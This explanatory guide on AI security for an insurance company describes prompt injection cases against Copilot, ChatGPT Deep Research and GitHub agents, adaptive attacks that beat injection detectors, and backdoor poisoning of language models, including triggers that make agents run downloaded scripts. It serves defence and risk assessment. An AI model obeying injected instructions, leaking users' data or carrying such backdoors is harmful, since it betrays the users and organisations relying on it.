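According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, and reports that Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Ravia adds that, as far as his team knew, customers had no setting that would have prevented the leak. He recommends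 his own company's guardrails as the remedy, but a buyer should want independent tests of them.

Copilot had similar flaws before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot hide inbox data in a link, though the victim had to click it. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports another one-click flaw. This may be the same flaw as in Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a record from 4 June that does not use the name SearchLeak. That record rates the flaw critical and lists no known exploitation. Microsoft fixed each flaw, but the model still received text from strangers together with private data.

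### What adaptive testing did to the defenders' figures

Many defences are designed to help the model separate data from instructions. Spotlighting marks which parts of the prompt to trust and tells the model to follow the marks. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Some products use a detector, a second model that blocks suspicious text. Developers usually test these defences with a fixed collection of known attacks, but real attackers can change their wording when an attempt fails.

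In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence. Some of the defences are meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers, and the others are meant to stop prompt injection. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The researchers then used a program to generate variants, score the results and improve the best ones over many rounds, and more than 95% of these attacks succeeded.

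| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

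The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together beat the defence every time, while the automated search beat it 69% of the time. Many successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, and one presented the harmful step as company policy. A detector strict enough to catch these texts would also block many genuine letters.

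The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the products. The tests also used a strong attacker. The program that attacked the detectors could see each detector's confidence score, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing. A fraudster who posts one letter to the insurer has a lower chance of success, because he sees no score and may never learn whether the letter worked. But he can buy the same detector to practise on, and he can send more letters. If each letter has a 1% chance of success, a hundred letters give him about a 63% chance of at least one success.

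Later work supports the main finding. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that broke all eight of the injection defences it examined. The benchmark lets an attacker query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. It also tries attacks prepared on a different agent, which is closer to the fraudster's position. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that training the model to resist injected instructions has the same problem when the training attacks are too narrow.

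Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The insurer can reasonably install one, provided that nothing valuable depends on it alone.

### Approved sources, signatures and review

The insurer can limit the index to approved sources, such as manuals that its own staff wrote. Repair shops then can't plant text in the index, but the assistant also can't answer questions about their letters, which may be what clerks mainly want it for. A separate index for outside text is a good compromise, because the software can then identify which answers used outside text.

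The approved list has to include anything the assistant saves to its own memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes CoSnitch, a set of flaws in Copilot that the security firm Varonis reported in December 2025. One of them let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions remained even after the user changed their password. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws. An assistant with a memory should save only what its user confirms, and the user should be able to inspect and delete what is saved.

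Digital signatures let the system detect changes made to a document after its approval. When the knowledge manager approves a manual, software signs the hash of each passage with a secret key. Before adding a passage to the prompt, the system recomputes its hash and checks the signature, and it rejects the passage if someone has altered it in the index. A valid signature doesn't show that the text is true or current. The system should also check a list of withdrawn documents, because last year's repair limit would still have a valid signature.

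Reviewers who approve documents for the index can miss text that is invisible on the page. *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack that hid instructions in a comment the web page did not display. When a programmer opened a workspace from that page, GitHub's assistant received the comment and could leak an access token. Microsoft has patched the flaw. Reviewers should therefore read the plain text that goes into the index, not the formatted page. This is feasible for manuals, which change a few times a year, but reading 200 letters a day at two minutes each would take more than six and a half hours.

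### Blocking the ways out

If the assistant can't send anything to an outsider, a planted instruction can't steal data. The simplest measure is to show only plain text in the chat window, without images or links. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon did something close to this when it stopped its assistant, Amazon Q for Business, from displaying links after a researcher found a leak.

Staff need links to the documents behind an answer. The model can output a document number, say 4127, and the chat window can look it up and build the internal link. Because the model never writes an address, an attacker can't get it to hide data in one. This is more reliable than searching the model's output for bad links, which is where Copilot's filter failed. If the insurer keeps a list of approved sites, it should check whether any of them will fetch other addresses on request.

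Controls in the browser miss requests that start elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can read a user's mail and browse the web. A hidden instruction in an email could make Deep Research send inbox data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's computer and the employer's monitoring might show nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that a variant called ZombieAgent got around limits on building new web addresses. It used a prepared list with one address for each character and conveyed the data through its choice of addresses.

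A block also has to cover every request. Reprompt, the attack the article is named after, got past a safeguard in the consumer version of Copilot that applied only to the first request in a conversation. The insurer should put the block in the network around the assistant, where it applies to every connection, and ask its supplier to do the same on the supplier's servers.

### Keeping private data and outside text apart

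The insurer can stop data theft by keeping private data from the model, keeping outside text from it, or blocking every way it can send data out. Any one of these works even if the model follows every instruction it reads, so the defense doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

GitLost shows this combination in a newer product. Cross (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* that in July the security firm Noma disclosed a flaw in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which let companies run agents on their code. Anyone could post a request on a company's public project, and the affected agent that read it could also access all of the company's other projects, including private ones. The agent at first refused the researchers' instruction but followed it after they added one word. The attack would not have exposed anything private if the agent had been able to read only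 the public project.

The insurer can divide its assistant's work so that no task has all three.

| Task | Private data | Outside text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from manuals and staff files | What the user may read | None | None needed |
| Summarise a repair shop's letter | That claim only | The letter | None |
| Look something up on the web | None | Web pages | Web requests |

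As with the agent, ordinary software has to choose the task. Each task also needs a new conversation, or a letter from an earlier task will still be in the prompt when a web search begins. Copied text is harder to control, because if a clerk pastes a paragraph from the letter into a staff file, the paragraph loses its label and enters the index as the insurer's own text. The staff task should therefore have no way to send data outside either, even though it supposedly contains nothing from outside.

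Some useful tasks need what the division forbids. A clerk may want to compare the letter with fifty similar claims and mail the result to the repair shop. The assistant can make the comparison without being able to send anything out, and the clerk can then copy what she needs into a message herself. She will have to read the comparison critically, because blocking outgoing data doesn't protect against a false figure in the letter. If the assistant can also change records, a planted instruction could do damage without sending anything out, so tasks that involve outside text should not have write access.

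## Training data that is too scarce or unchecked

If the insurer finds a planted letter in the assistant's index, it can delete the letter to stop the assistant from using it. Deleting a poisoned claim from the classifier's training data has no effect until the insurer retrains the classifier, because the claim has already shaped the parameters. The insurer therefore gains a lot by catching bad records before training, and it needs some idea of how many of them an attack needs to succeed.

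### What poisoned records do

If a bribed handler labels a repair shop's inflated claims "honest", the classifier learns to give low fraud scores to that shop's claims and similar ones. It may still score other claims as well as before.

An attacker might try to make the whole classifier worse, for example by labelling claims at random. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes flipped labels as a way to degrade overall performance and contrasts them with backdoors, which preserve accuracy on clean inputs. General damage is the easiest kind to notice because it lowers the score on a trusted test set.

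An attacker can plant a backdoor using only correctly labelled data, so rechecking every label would find no mistakes. Suppose a broker ends eighty small, genuine claims with the same odd greeting, and handlers correctly label them all "honest". If the greeting appears nowhere else, the classifier may learn to treat it as a sign of honesty, and the broker can later add it to a false claim.

These attacks are easier when data is scarce, because each bad record has more weight. That weight depends on the number of similar records, which is often much smaller than the whole dataset. The insurer may have 200,000 claims but only 30 for burnt caravans. Ten false labels among those 30 would affect only 0.005% of the data, but a third of the classifier's examples of burnt caravans. An assessor should therefore count the examples of each kind of claim. If a kind has very few, a person should decide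 those claims instead of the classifier.

### Whether a larger dataset helps

ENISA recommends enlarging the dataset when data is scarce. This works well against an attack that needs a fixed share of the data. If the share is 0.1%, the attacker must plant 1,000 documents in a dataset of 1 million, but 100,000 in a dataset of 100 million. The same growth does not make an attack harder if it needs 250 documents regardless of the dataset's size, even though 250 documents are only 0.00025% of the larger dataset.

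For general degradation the share probably matters most. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law in the share $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

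If $a$ is 1, cutting the share of poisoned documents to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth, and if $a$ is 2, it cuts the damage to a hundredth. The measured value of $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so nobody can look up the right value for their own system. The models compared had trained on equal amounts of text, so the number of poisoned documents rose with the share. The result is consistent with ENISA's advice but does not prove it.

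ENISA suggests data augmentation to enlarge the dataset. Augmentation creates altered copies of existing records, such as a claim with some words replaced by synonyms. It does not dilute poisoned data, because it copies the poisoned records too. If 10 of 1,000 claims are poisoned and the insurer makes nine altered copies of each claim, it ends up with 100 poisoned claims out of 10,000, which is still 1%. If the insurer copies only rare kinds of fraud to balance the data, and the poisoned claims are among them, the poisoned share rises too. Augmentation may still improve accuracy, but it should come after the checks on the data.

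### The 250-document experiment

ENISA warned in 2021 that a larger dataset helps less against backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much less it helps. The group included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Because larger models are normally trained on more text, they gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

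The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

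The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

| Model | Share of training tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Backdoor learned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | Yes |

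The pattern also held for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Many companies fine-tune language models, though few train one from scratch. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor that makes it answer in German. The backdoor reached a success rate above 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

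An assessor shouldn't treat 250 documents as a universal threshold. In one set of fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers made the model learn more slowly. Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and a more complicated one may take more documents. The study also didn't cover models above 13 billion parameters or classifiers like the insurer's.

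The study also leaves open whether such backdoors last. When the researchers trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. The rate for a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model fell to almost zero after similar training. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, which a company that has been attacked usually does not.

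### Later results on dilution and survival

Later experiments show that an attack's success can depend on the share of poisoned examples rather than on a fixed number. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of the model Gemma-3 with another model's answers, which passed on that model's attitude to Catholicism. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 among 10,000. One plausible explanation is that clean data contains many examples that counteract a general attitude but hardly any that contradict a rare trigger.

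*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean data can help the attacker. The backdoor made a model respond to "Michael" in German and to other prompts normally. Qwen3-8B hardly learned this from 100,000 poisoned examples alone, with a success rate of at most 4.0%, perhaps because it had no clean examples to show when the rule did not apply. When 100,000 clean examples were added, about 500 poisoned ones were enough to teach it the backdoor, though 400 were not. Adding more clean data weakened the attack with 500 poisoned examples. With 1,500, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% however much clean data the researchers added, up to 400,000 examples.

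Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. In the most effective version, the poisoned documents were ordinary-looking technical texts saying that a certain kind of file path calls for a command that downloads and runs a script. The researchers then used only clean data to train the models into agents that operate a computer.

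Each request was tried 32 times, and the attack counted as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests to the largest agent and 13.1% of requests to the smallest. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, it succeeded on 10.5% of requests to the largest agent. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a two-hundredth of the original amount, the rare string still worked for 1.4% of requests, though this result comes from a single training run. All the models read the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. It is good evidence, however, that later training on clean data does not reliably undo the poisoning.

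Poison that shifts opinions seems to fade more. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers added text that favoured one option over another to public discussions in the training data. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured option 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. After further training on instructions, that model kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Larger models kept less of the poison here but more in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, so a model's size is a poor guide to its safety.

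The insurer has good reasons to collect more data, especially on rare claims such as those for burnt caravans, but it shouldn't count the extra data as protection against backdoors.

### What planting documents costs

These numbers matter more because getting malicious data into training sets can be cheap, as *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed. Large image datasets often consist of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In a simulation on their own copy, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, and the trained model misclassified the targeted image in the intended way 60% of the time.

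They also studied Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that many developers use for training. The snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order, so a vandal could edit an article just before it was copied and leave editors no time to undo the change. The researchers estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, ignoring limits such as bans on suspicious users. They did not poison any public data and found no sign that anybody had used the expired-domain attack.

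One remedy is to hold a snapshot back before release while trusted editors correct it. By one estimate, editors undo about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. The insurer could similarly wait a month before training on new labels, so that complaints and audits can correct some of them first, but the classifier would then learn about new kinds of fraud a month later.

### Recording origins and fixing versions

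The insurer should note who supplied each training record, who labelled it and when. ENISA also asks organisations to judge how much they trust each source, including whoever issued the labels. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends keeping outside data in a separate area from training data, so that a person or program with access to the outside data can't alter the training data.

A record of where training data came from doesn't stop a bribed claims handler from adding false labels, because he is a trusted employee entering them through the normal system. The record is more useful afterwards, when the insurer needs to find everything he labelled. But the insurer can't use it for this if someone has merged several files in a spreadsheet and dropped the column with the handlers' names.

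Hashes can protect training records as they protect the manuals in the assistant's index. OWASP considers hashing dataset entries of the utmost importance. The data team should store the hashes where the people who edit the data can't change them, and the training job should reject any record that no longer matches its hash. If an investigator later finds that a claim labeled "honest" was fraudulent, the team should create a new version of the dataset and note the reason, so that the correction doesn't look like tampering.

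A hash can reveal changes made after it was computed, but not poison that was already in the data. Hash checks also reject data that has changed for harmless reasons. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 62%, though many of them had probably just changed size or format. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it.

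Hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts verified them. The insurer can avoid most of these problems by keeping its own copy of all its training data.

### Checking labellers and screening records

A second handler can check labels by relabeling a random sample without seeing the first answers. Suppose a bribed handler labels 400 claims a month, 20 of them falsely, and a colleague relabels a random 20 of the 400. The colleague has about a 35% chance of seeing none of the false labels in one month, and about a 4% chance over three months.

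A disputed label doesn't prove fraud, because honest handlers disagree too. The insurer should look at where the disagreements occur. Three disputed labels out of 60 are unremarkable if they are scattered, but suspicious if all three concern one repair shop. It makes sense to draw extra samples wherever a single handler supplies most of the labels. The check fails if the second handler is part of the scheme, and it can't detect the broker's greeting, because those labels are correct.

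Screening software checks the records themselves. It can flag a claim whose label differs from those of the most similar claims, group nearly identical texts, and list phrases that appear almost entirely under one label and from one source. That last search could find the greeting, but it would also flag a standard signature that a broker's office adds to every letter, so someone has to review the results. If the software flags 1% of 200,000 claims and each takes three minutes to review, the work takes 100 hours.

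Deleting everything the software flags would remove many honest but unusual claims, such as the beekeeper's, and leave even less data where it is already scarce.

Screening is harder still for text from the web, because a filter has to catch nearly all the poison. If an attack needs 250 documents and the attacker plants 5,000, a filter that catches 95% still leaves the 250 needed. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, poisoning 0.1% of the text took about 500,000 documents. A filter that removed 99.5% of them would have left 2,500, and the backdoor still occasionally worked with that many. The poisoned documents also read like ordinary technical writing, which gives a filter little to recognise.

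Tracing odd behaviour back to the training data can also fail. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned fine-tuning examples contained only seven different years, but the resulting models produced 39 different years on average. A reviewer who searched the poisoned examples for a strange year from a model's answer would usually have found nothing.

### Training on separate parts and voting

The insurer can also limit the effect of a few bad records through its choice of training method. ENISA suggests bagging, which trains several models on random samples of the data and combines their answers. But the samples usually overlap, so one poisoned record can influence many of the models. Training each model on a separate part of the data guarantees that one poisoned record can influence only one model.

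Suppose the insurer divides its claims into 50 parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every new claim. On one claim, 35 vote "fraud" and 15 vote "honest". A poisoned record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser. If the winner has $v_1$ votes and the loser $v_2$, then $k$ poisoned records can't change the result as long as

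$$v_1 - k > v_2 + k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k < \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2} = \frac{35 - 15}{2} = 10$$

With nine poisoned records, the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and the result is still "fraud". Ten can at most force a tie, which the insurer can send to an investigator, and eleven could reverse the result. These limits hold whatever the records contain, so the insurer doesn't have to identify the poisoned ones.

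The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break:

- A fixed rule, for example one based on the claim number, has to assign each record to its part. Otherwise one new record could shift many others.
- Training on the same part has to give the same model every time, so the data team must fix any random choices.
- Augmentation has to come after the division, or copies of a poisoned record will end up in several parts.
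- The 50 models must not share anything that learned from the whole dataset. If they all start from the same poisoned model, all 50 votes are suspect.

Even then, nine records are not many, and an attacker with 250 could put five into every part. The guarantee also varies from claim to claim. When the vote is 26 to 24, there is no guarantee at all, because one poisoned record could force a tie. Voting also makes the scarcity worse. Each model learns from 4,000 claims instead of 200,000, and since there are only 30 burnt caravans, at least 20 of the 50 models will see none. The method is hardly practical for a large language model, because each copy would learn from a fiftieth of the text.

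The same method protects the insurer better if it divides the data by handler. If all of a handler's labels go into the same part, a dishonest handler can change only one vote, however many false labels he enters. A vote of 35 to 15 then withstands nine dishonest handlers out of sixty. But each model learns the habits of only one or two people, and this version doesn't stop the broker, whose claims go to many handlers.

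### Testing the finished model for backdoors

Ordinary accuracy tests are nearly useless for detecting backdoors. After the first stage of training, the 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents also never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of harmless requests.

For classifiers, ENISA recommends a test called STRIP, which disturbs an input many times and observes how much the predictions vary. The insurer could make 100 copies of a claim and replace half the words in each with words from other claims. The classifier's answers for a normal claim should vary, because the replacements change the evidence. If the claim contains a trigger that survives in most copies, the answer will hardly change. Entropy measures the variation:

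$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of copies that receive answer $c$. An even split between "fraud" and "honest" gives an entropy of 1, while 99 "honest" answers and one "fraud" answer give about 0.08.

STRIP can find a backdoor only if the trigger is in one of the inputs it alters. A test on last year's claims will miss the greeting if the broker's claims are not among them, so testing new claims as they arrive makes more sense. But then the classifier has to score every claim 100 more times, and ENISA warns that the extra computation may be too much for large datasets. Replacing half the words may also break up a long trigger, and some honest claims will look suspicious because the evidence for them is strong throughout.

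Souly and colleagues sort defences against backdoors in language models into five groups. The table gives a likely weakness of each.

| Defence | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting inputs | Looks for odd, unpredictable words | Genuine text is full of oddities, and a file path is not odd |
| Reconstructing triggers | Searches for text that sets off bad behaviour | The search covers only the kinds of trigger its designers expected |
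| Altering inputs | Changes the wording to break the trigger | The trigger may lie in the meaning, which the new wording keeps |
| Repairing the model | Trains it on clean data or removes suspicious parts | This can be ineffective for large models |
| Inspecting the model | Compares it with known clean and backdoored models | A new kind of backdoor may not resemble the known ones |

Because these tests are unreliable, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky commands. The insurer could similarly check the claims its classifier clears for payment without review. If an investigator examines a random 2% of them before payment, the broker risks discovery every time he uses his greeting, even if nobody knows about the backdoor.

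The insurer can also measure how exposed it is. A colleague adds 20 genuine claims containing an invented phrase, all correctly labelled "honest", to an isolated copy of the data and runs the usual screening and training. She then adds the phrase to 500 known frauds and counts how many the new classifier misses with the phrase but catches without it. Repeating the test with 80 and then 300 added claims shows roughly how many poisoned records an attack on this classifier needs, which is more useful to the insurer than a figure from language models. She should also try a trigger that isn't a phrase, such as an unusual combination of claim amount and date, because screening that searches for repeated text won't find it.

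## Training against adversarial examples and testing the result

The insurer could check every label in its training data and still lose money to evasion, because a fraudster can leave that data alone and adjust his own claim until the classifier clears it. A classifier with two features is enough to show how this works.

### How small changes flip a decision

Suppose a simplified fraud classifier uses two numbers: $x_1$, how far the amount exceeds that of similar claims, and $x_2$, how much paperwork supports the claim. With weights of 1 and −2, its score is

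$$s(x) = x_1 - 2x_2$$

A positive score means "fraud". A false claim with features (0.5, 0.1) scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it goes to an investigator. Suppose the fraudster can change each feature by at most 0.15. He asks for a little less money, which lowers $x_1$ to 0.35, and adds some invented receipts, which raise $x_2$ to 0.25. The score becomes 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, and the insurer pays.

He moved each feature in the direction that lowers the score. Against a linear classifier like this one, no other change within the limit $\varepsilon$ does more damage, and the total drop is

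$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2|) = 0.15 \times 3 = 0.45$$

For this claim, the insurer can be certain that no change below 0.1 per feature will flip the decision, because 0.1 × 3 equals the original score of 0.3. But the sum grows with the number of features, which helps explain why images are easy to attack. If a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every pixel by 0.01 can move the score by 1, and nobody would notice.

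An attacker who has a neural network's parameters uses the gradient, because the network has no fixed weight for each feature. The simplest attack takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. For a linear classifier, no other change of that size increases the error more. In a neural network, the gradient changes along the way, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

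### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training minimises the average error on examples as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to minimise the average error on the worst version of each example:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\; \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

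Here $\delta$ is a change to the input and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can find the exact worst change for a large neural network in reasonable time, so the training loop approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training examples with their correct labels.
2. Move each example to a random point within its allowed range.
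3. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to the input, and move every feature a small step in the direction that increases the error. If a feature leaves its range, set it back to the edge.
4. Repeat the third step several times, for example seven.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the altered examples, keeping the correct labels.

Each gradient takes one forward and backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch, but this loop needs eight because the attack takes seven and the parameter update takes one. A three-hour monthly training run would therefore take about 24 hours.

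Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly against an attack with 20 steps. They called this significant but "still far from satisfactory".

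That figure depends on whether the attack came close to the worst allowed change. To check, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around a few images, and the final errors were always nearly the same. This doesn't rule out a much worse change that a gradient-based attack would miss, but later attacks have lowered the result only slightly. A network from the same work scores 44.04% on the public ranking RobustBench.

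### Which changes to allow and how hard to attack

The insurer can't copy the limit from the image experiments, because 8 colour levels don't apply to an insurance claim. For each feature, it should ask what a fraudster could change and still get paid. He can reword the accident report and ask for 10% less, but he can't change the date his policy began. Some features also have to change together; for example, a lower claim needs a lower repair estimate. If the insurer includes impossible changes in training, the classifier becomes less accurate in exchange for resisting attacks that nobody can make. Training also doesn't ensure that the classifier will resist a possible change that the insurer left out.

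The limit on the size of changes used in training also matters. In another experiment, Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits despite changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy fell sharply when the changes went slightly beyond that. But a larger limit is not always better, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could read.

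Engineers also choose how strong an attack to use during training. A one-step attack on each batch takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training, but the network may not learn to resist stronger attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and ten-step training on images from 100 classes. At the smallest of four limits on the attack, networks trained with one and ten steps correctly classified 22.68% and 23.78% of attacked images. At the largest limit, accuracy was 0% with one-step training and 4.13% with ten-step training. A modified one-step method reached 3.46% at that limit, so one-step training can work if engineers test the network with a strong attack afterwards.

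The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, they ended up with networks that gave the same answer to every image. Training for too long can also make a network less accurate under attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which accuracy on attacked test images peaked partway through training and then fell significantly. The data team should therefore attack each saved version of the model on claims outside the training data and keep the version that is most accurate under attack.

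### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some with access to the network's parameters and some without. RobustBench records the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, and lowers this share when someone finds a better attack. These rows come from its CIFAR-10 ranking as of April 2026, with the same limit of 8 colour levels.

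| Network | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Larger network, 2020, no extra data | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Same network with extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Top of the ranking, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Network with a proof of robustness | 44.73% | 32.64% |

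Networks have become much more robust since 2017, but an attacker can still make the best one fail on more than a quarter of these small photographs. The last row shows a different approach. For 32.24% of the images, the developers can prove that no allowed change will fool the network, close to the 32.64% that survived the attacks. The proof will hold against any new attack that makes only allowed changes, but the network gets more than half of unaltered images wrong.

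The table understates the top network's loss of ordinary accuracy, at about one point, because the ordinary network it is compared with is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit on the attacker's changes as in the table, robust networks were on average 7.59 points less accurate on ordinary images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the average loss was 8.52 points, even though the attacker could make changes only half as large. Bunzel took the ordinary ImageNet figures from networks trained with an older recipe, so the loss against newer ones would probably be greater.

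Recent ImageNet networks do better than that average. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists one that classifies 78.8% of ordinary images and 60.1% of attacked images correctly, after training with only three attack steps per batch.

Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how often somebody attacks. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, $c_0$ and $c_1$ the accuracy of the ordinary and the robust model on unaltered inputs, and $r$ the robust model's accuracy under attack. If the ordinary model fails on every altered input and all errors cost the same, the robust model makes fewer errors when

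$$a\,r > (1-a)(c_0 - c_1)$$

In the 2017 results of Mądry and colleagues, $c_0 - c_1$ is 7.9 points and $r$ is 45.8%, so attackers would have to alter more than a threshold of 14.7% of inputs. The top and ordinary rows of the table give a threshold of about 1.5%. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, the thresholds fall to about 1.7% and 0.15%.

For the insurer, an ordinary error might delay an honest claim for a day while an investigator checks it, whereas a missed fraud could cost £5,000. The insurer should use its own costs in the comparison and repeat the calculation for each kind of claim. It could also keep the ordinary classifier for small claims and use the robust one only for claims above a certain amount.

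### How much more data robust learning needs

A robust classifier has to correctly classify each training example and every input within the allowed range around it, which takes more data to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that the difference in data needed can be large even in a simple case, whatever the training method or type of model.

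In their example, the data form two overlapping clouds of points with $d$ features each. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples that doesn't grow with $d$. Robust learning needs a number that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) restates the result as a lower bound. If the number of training examples $n$ satisfies

$$n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0\,d}}{8\log d}$$

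then any learning method has an expected error under attack of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1/d)$, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Here $n_0$ is a constant that reflects how many examples ordinary learning needs. Leaving the logarithm aside, going from 100 features to 10,000 multiplies the data needed for robust learning by ten.

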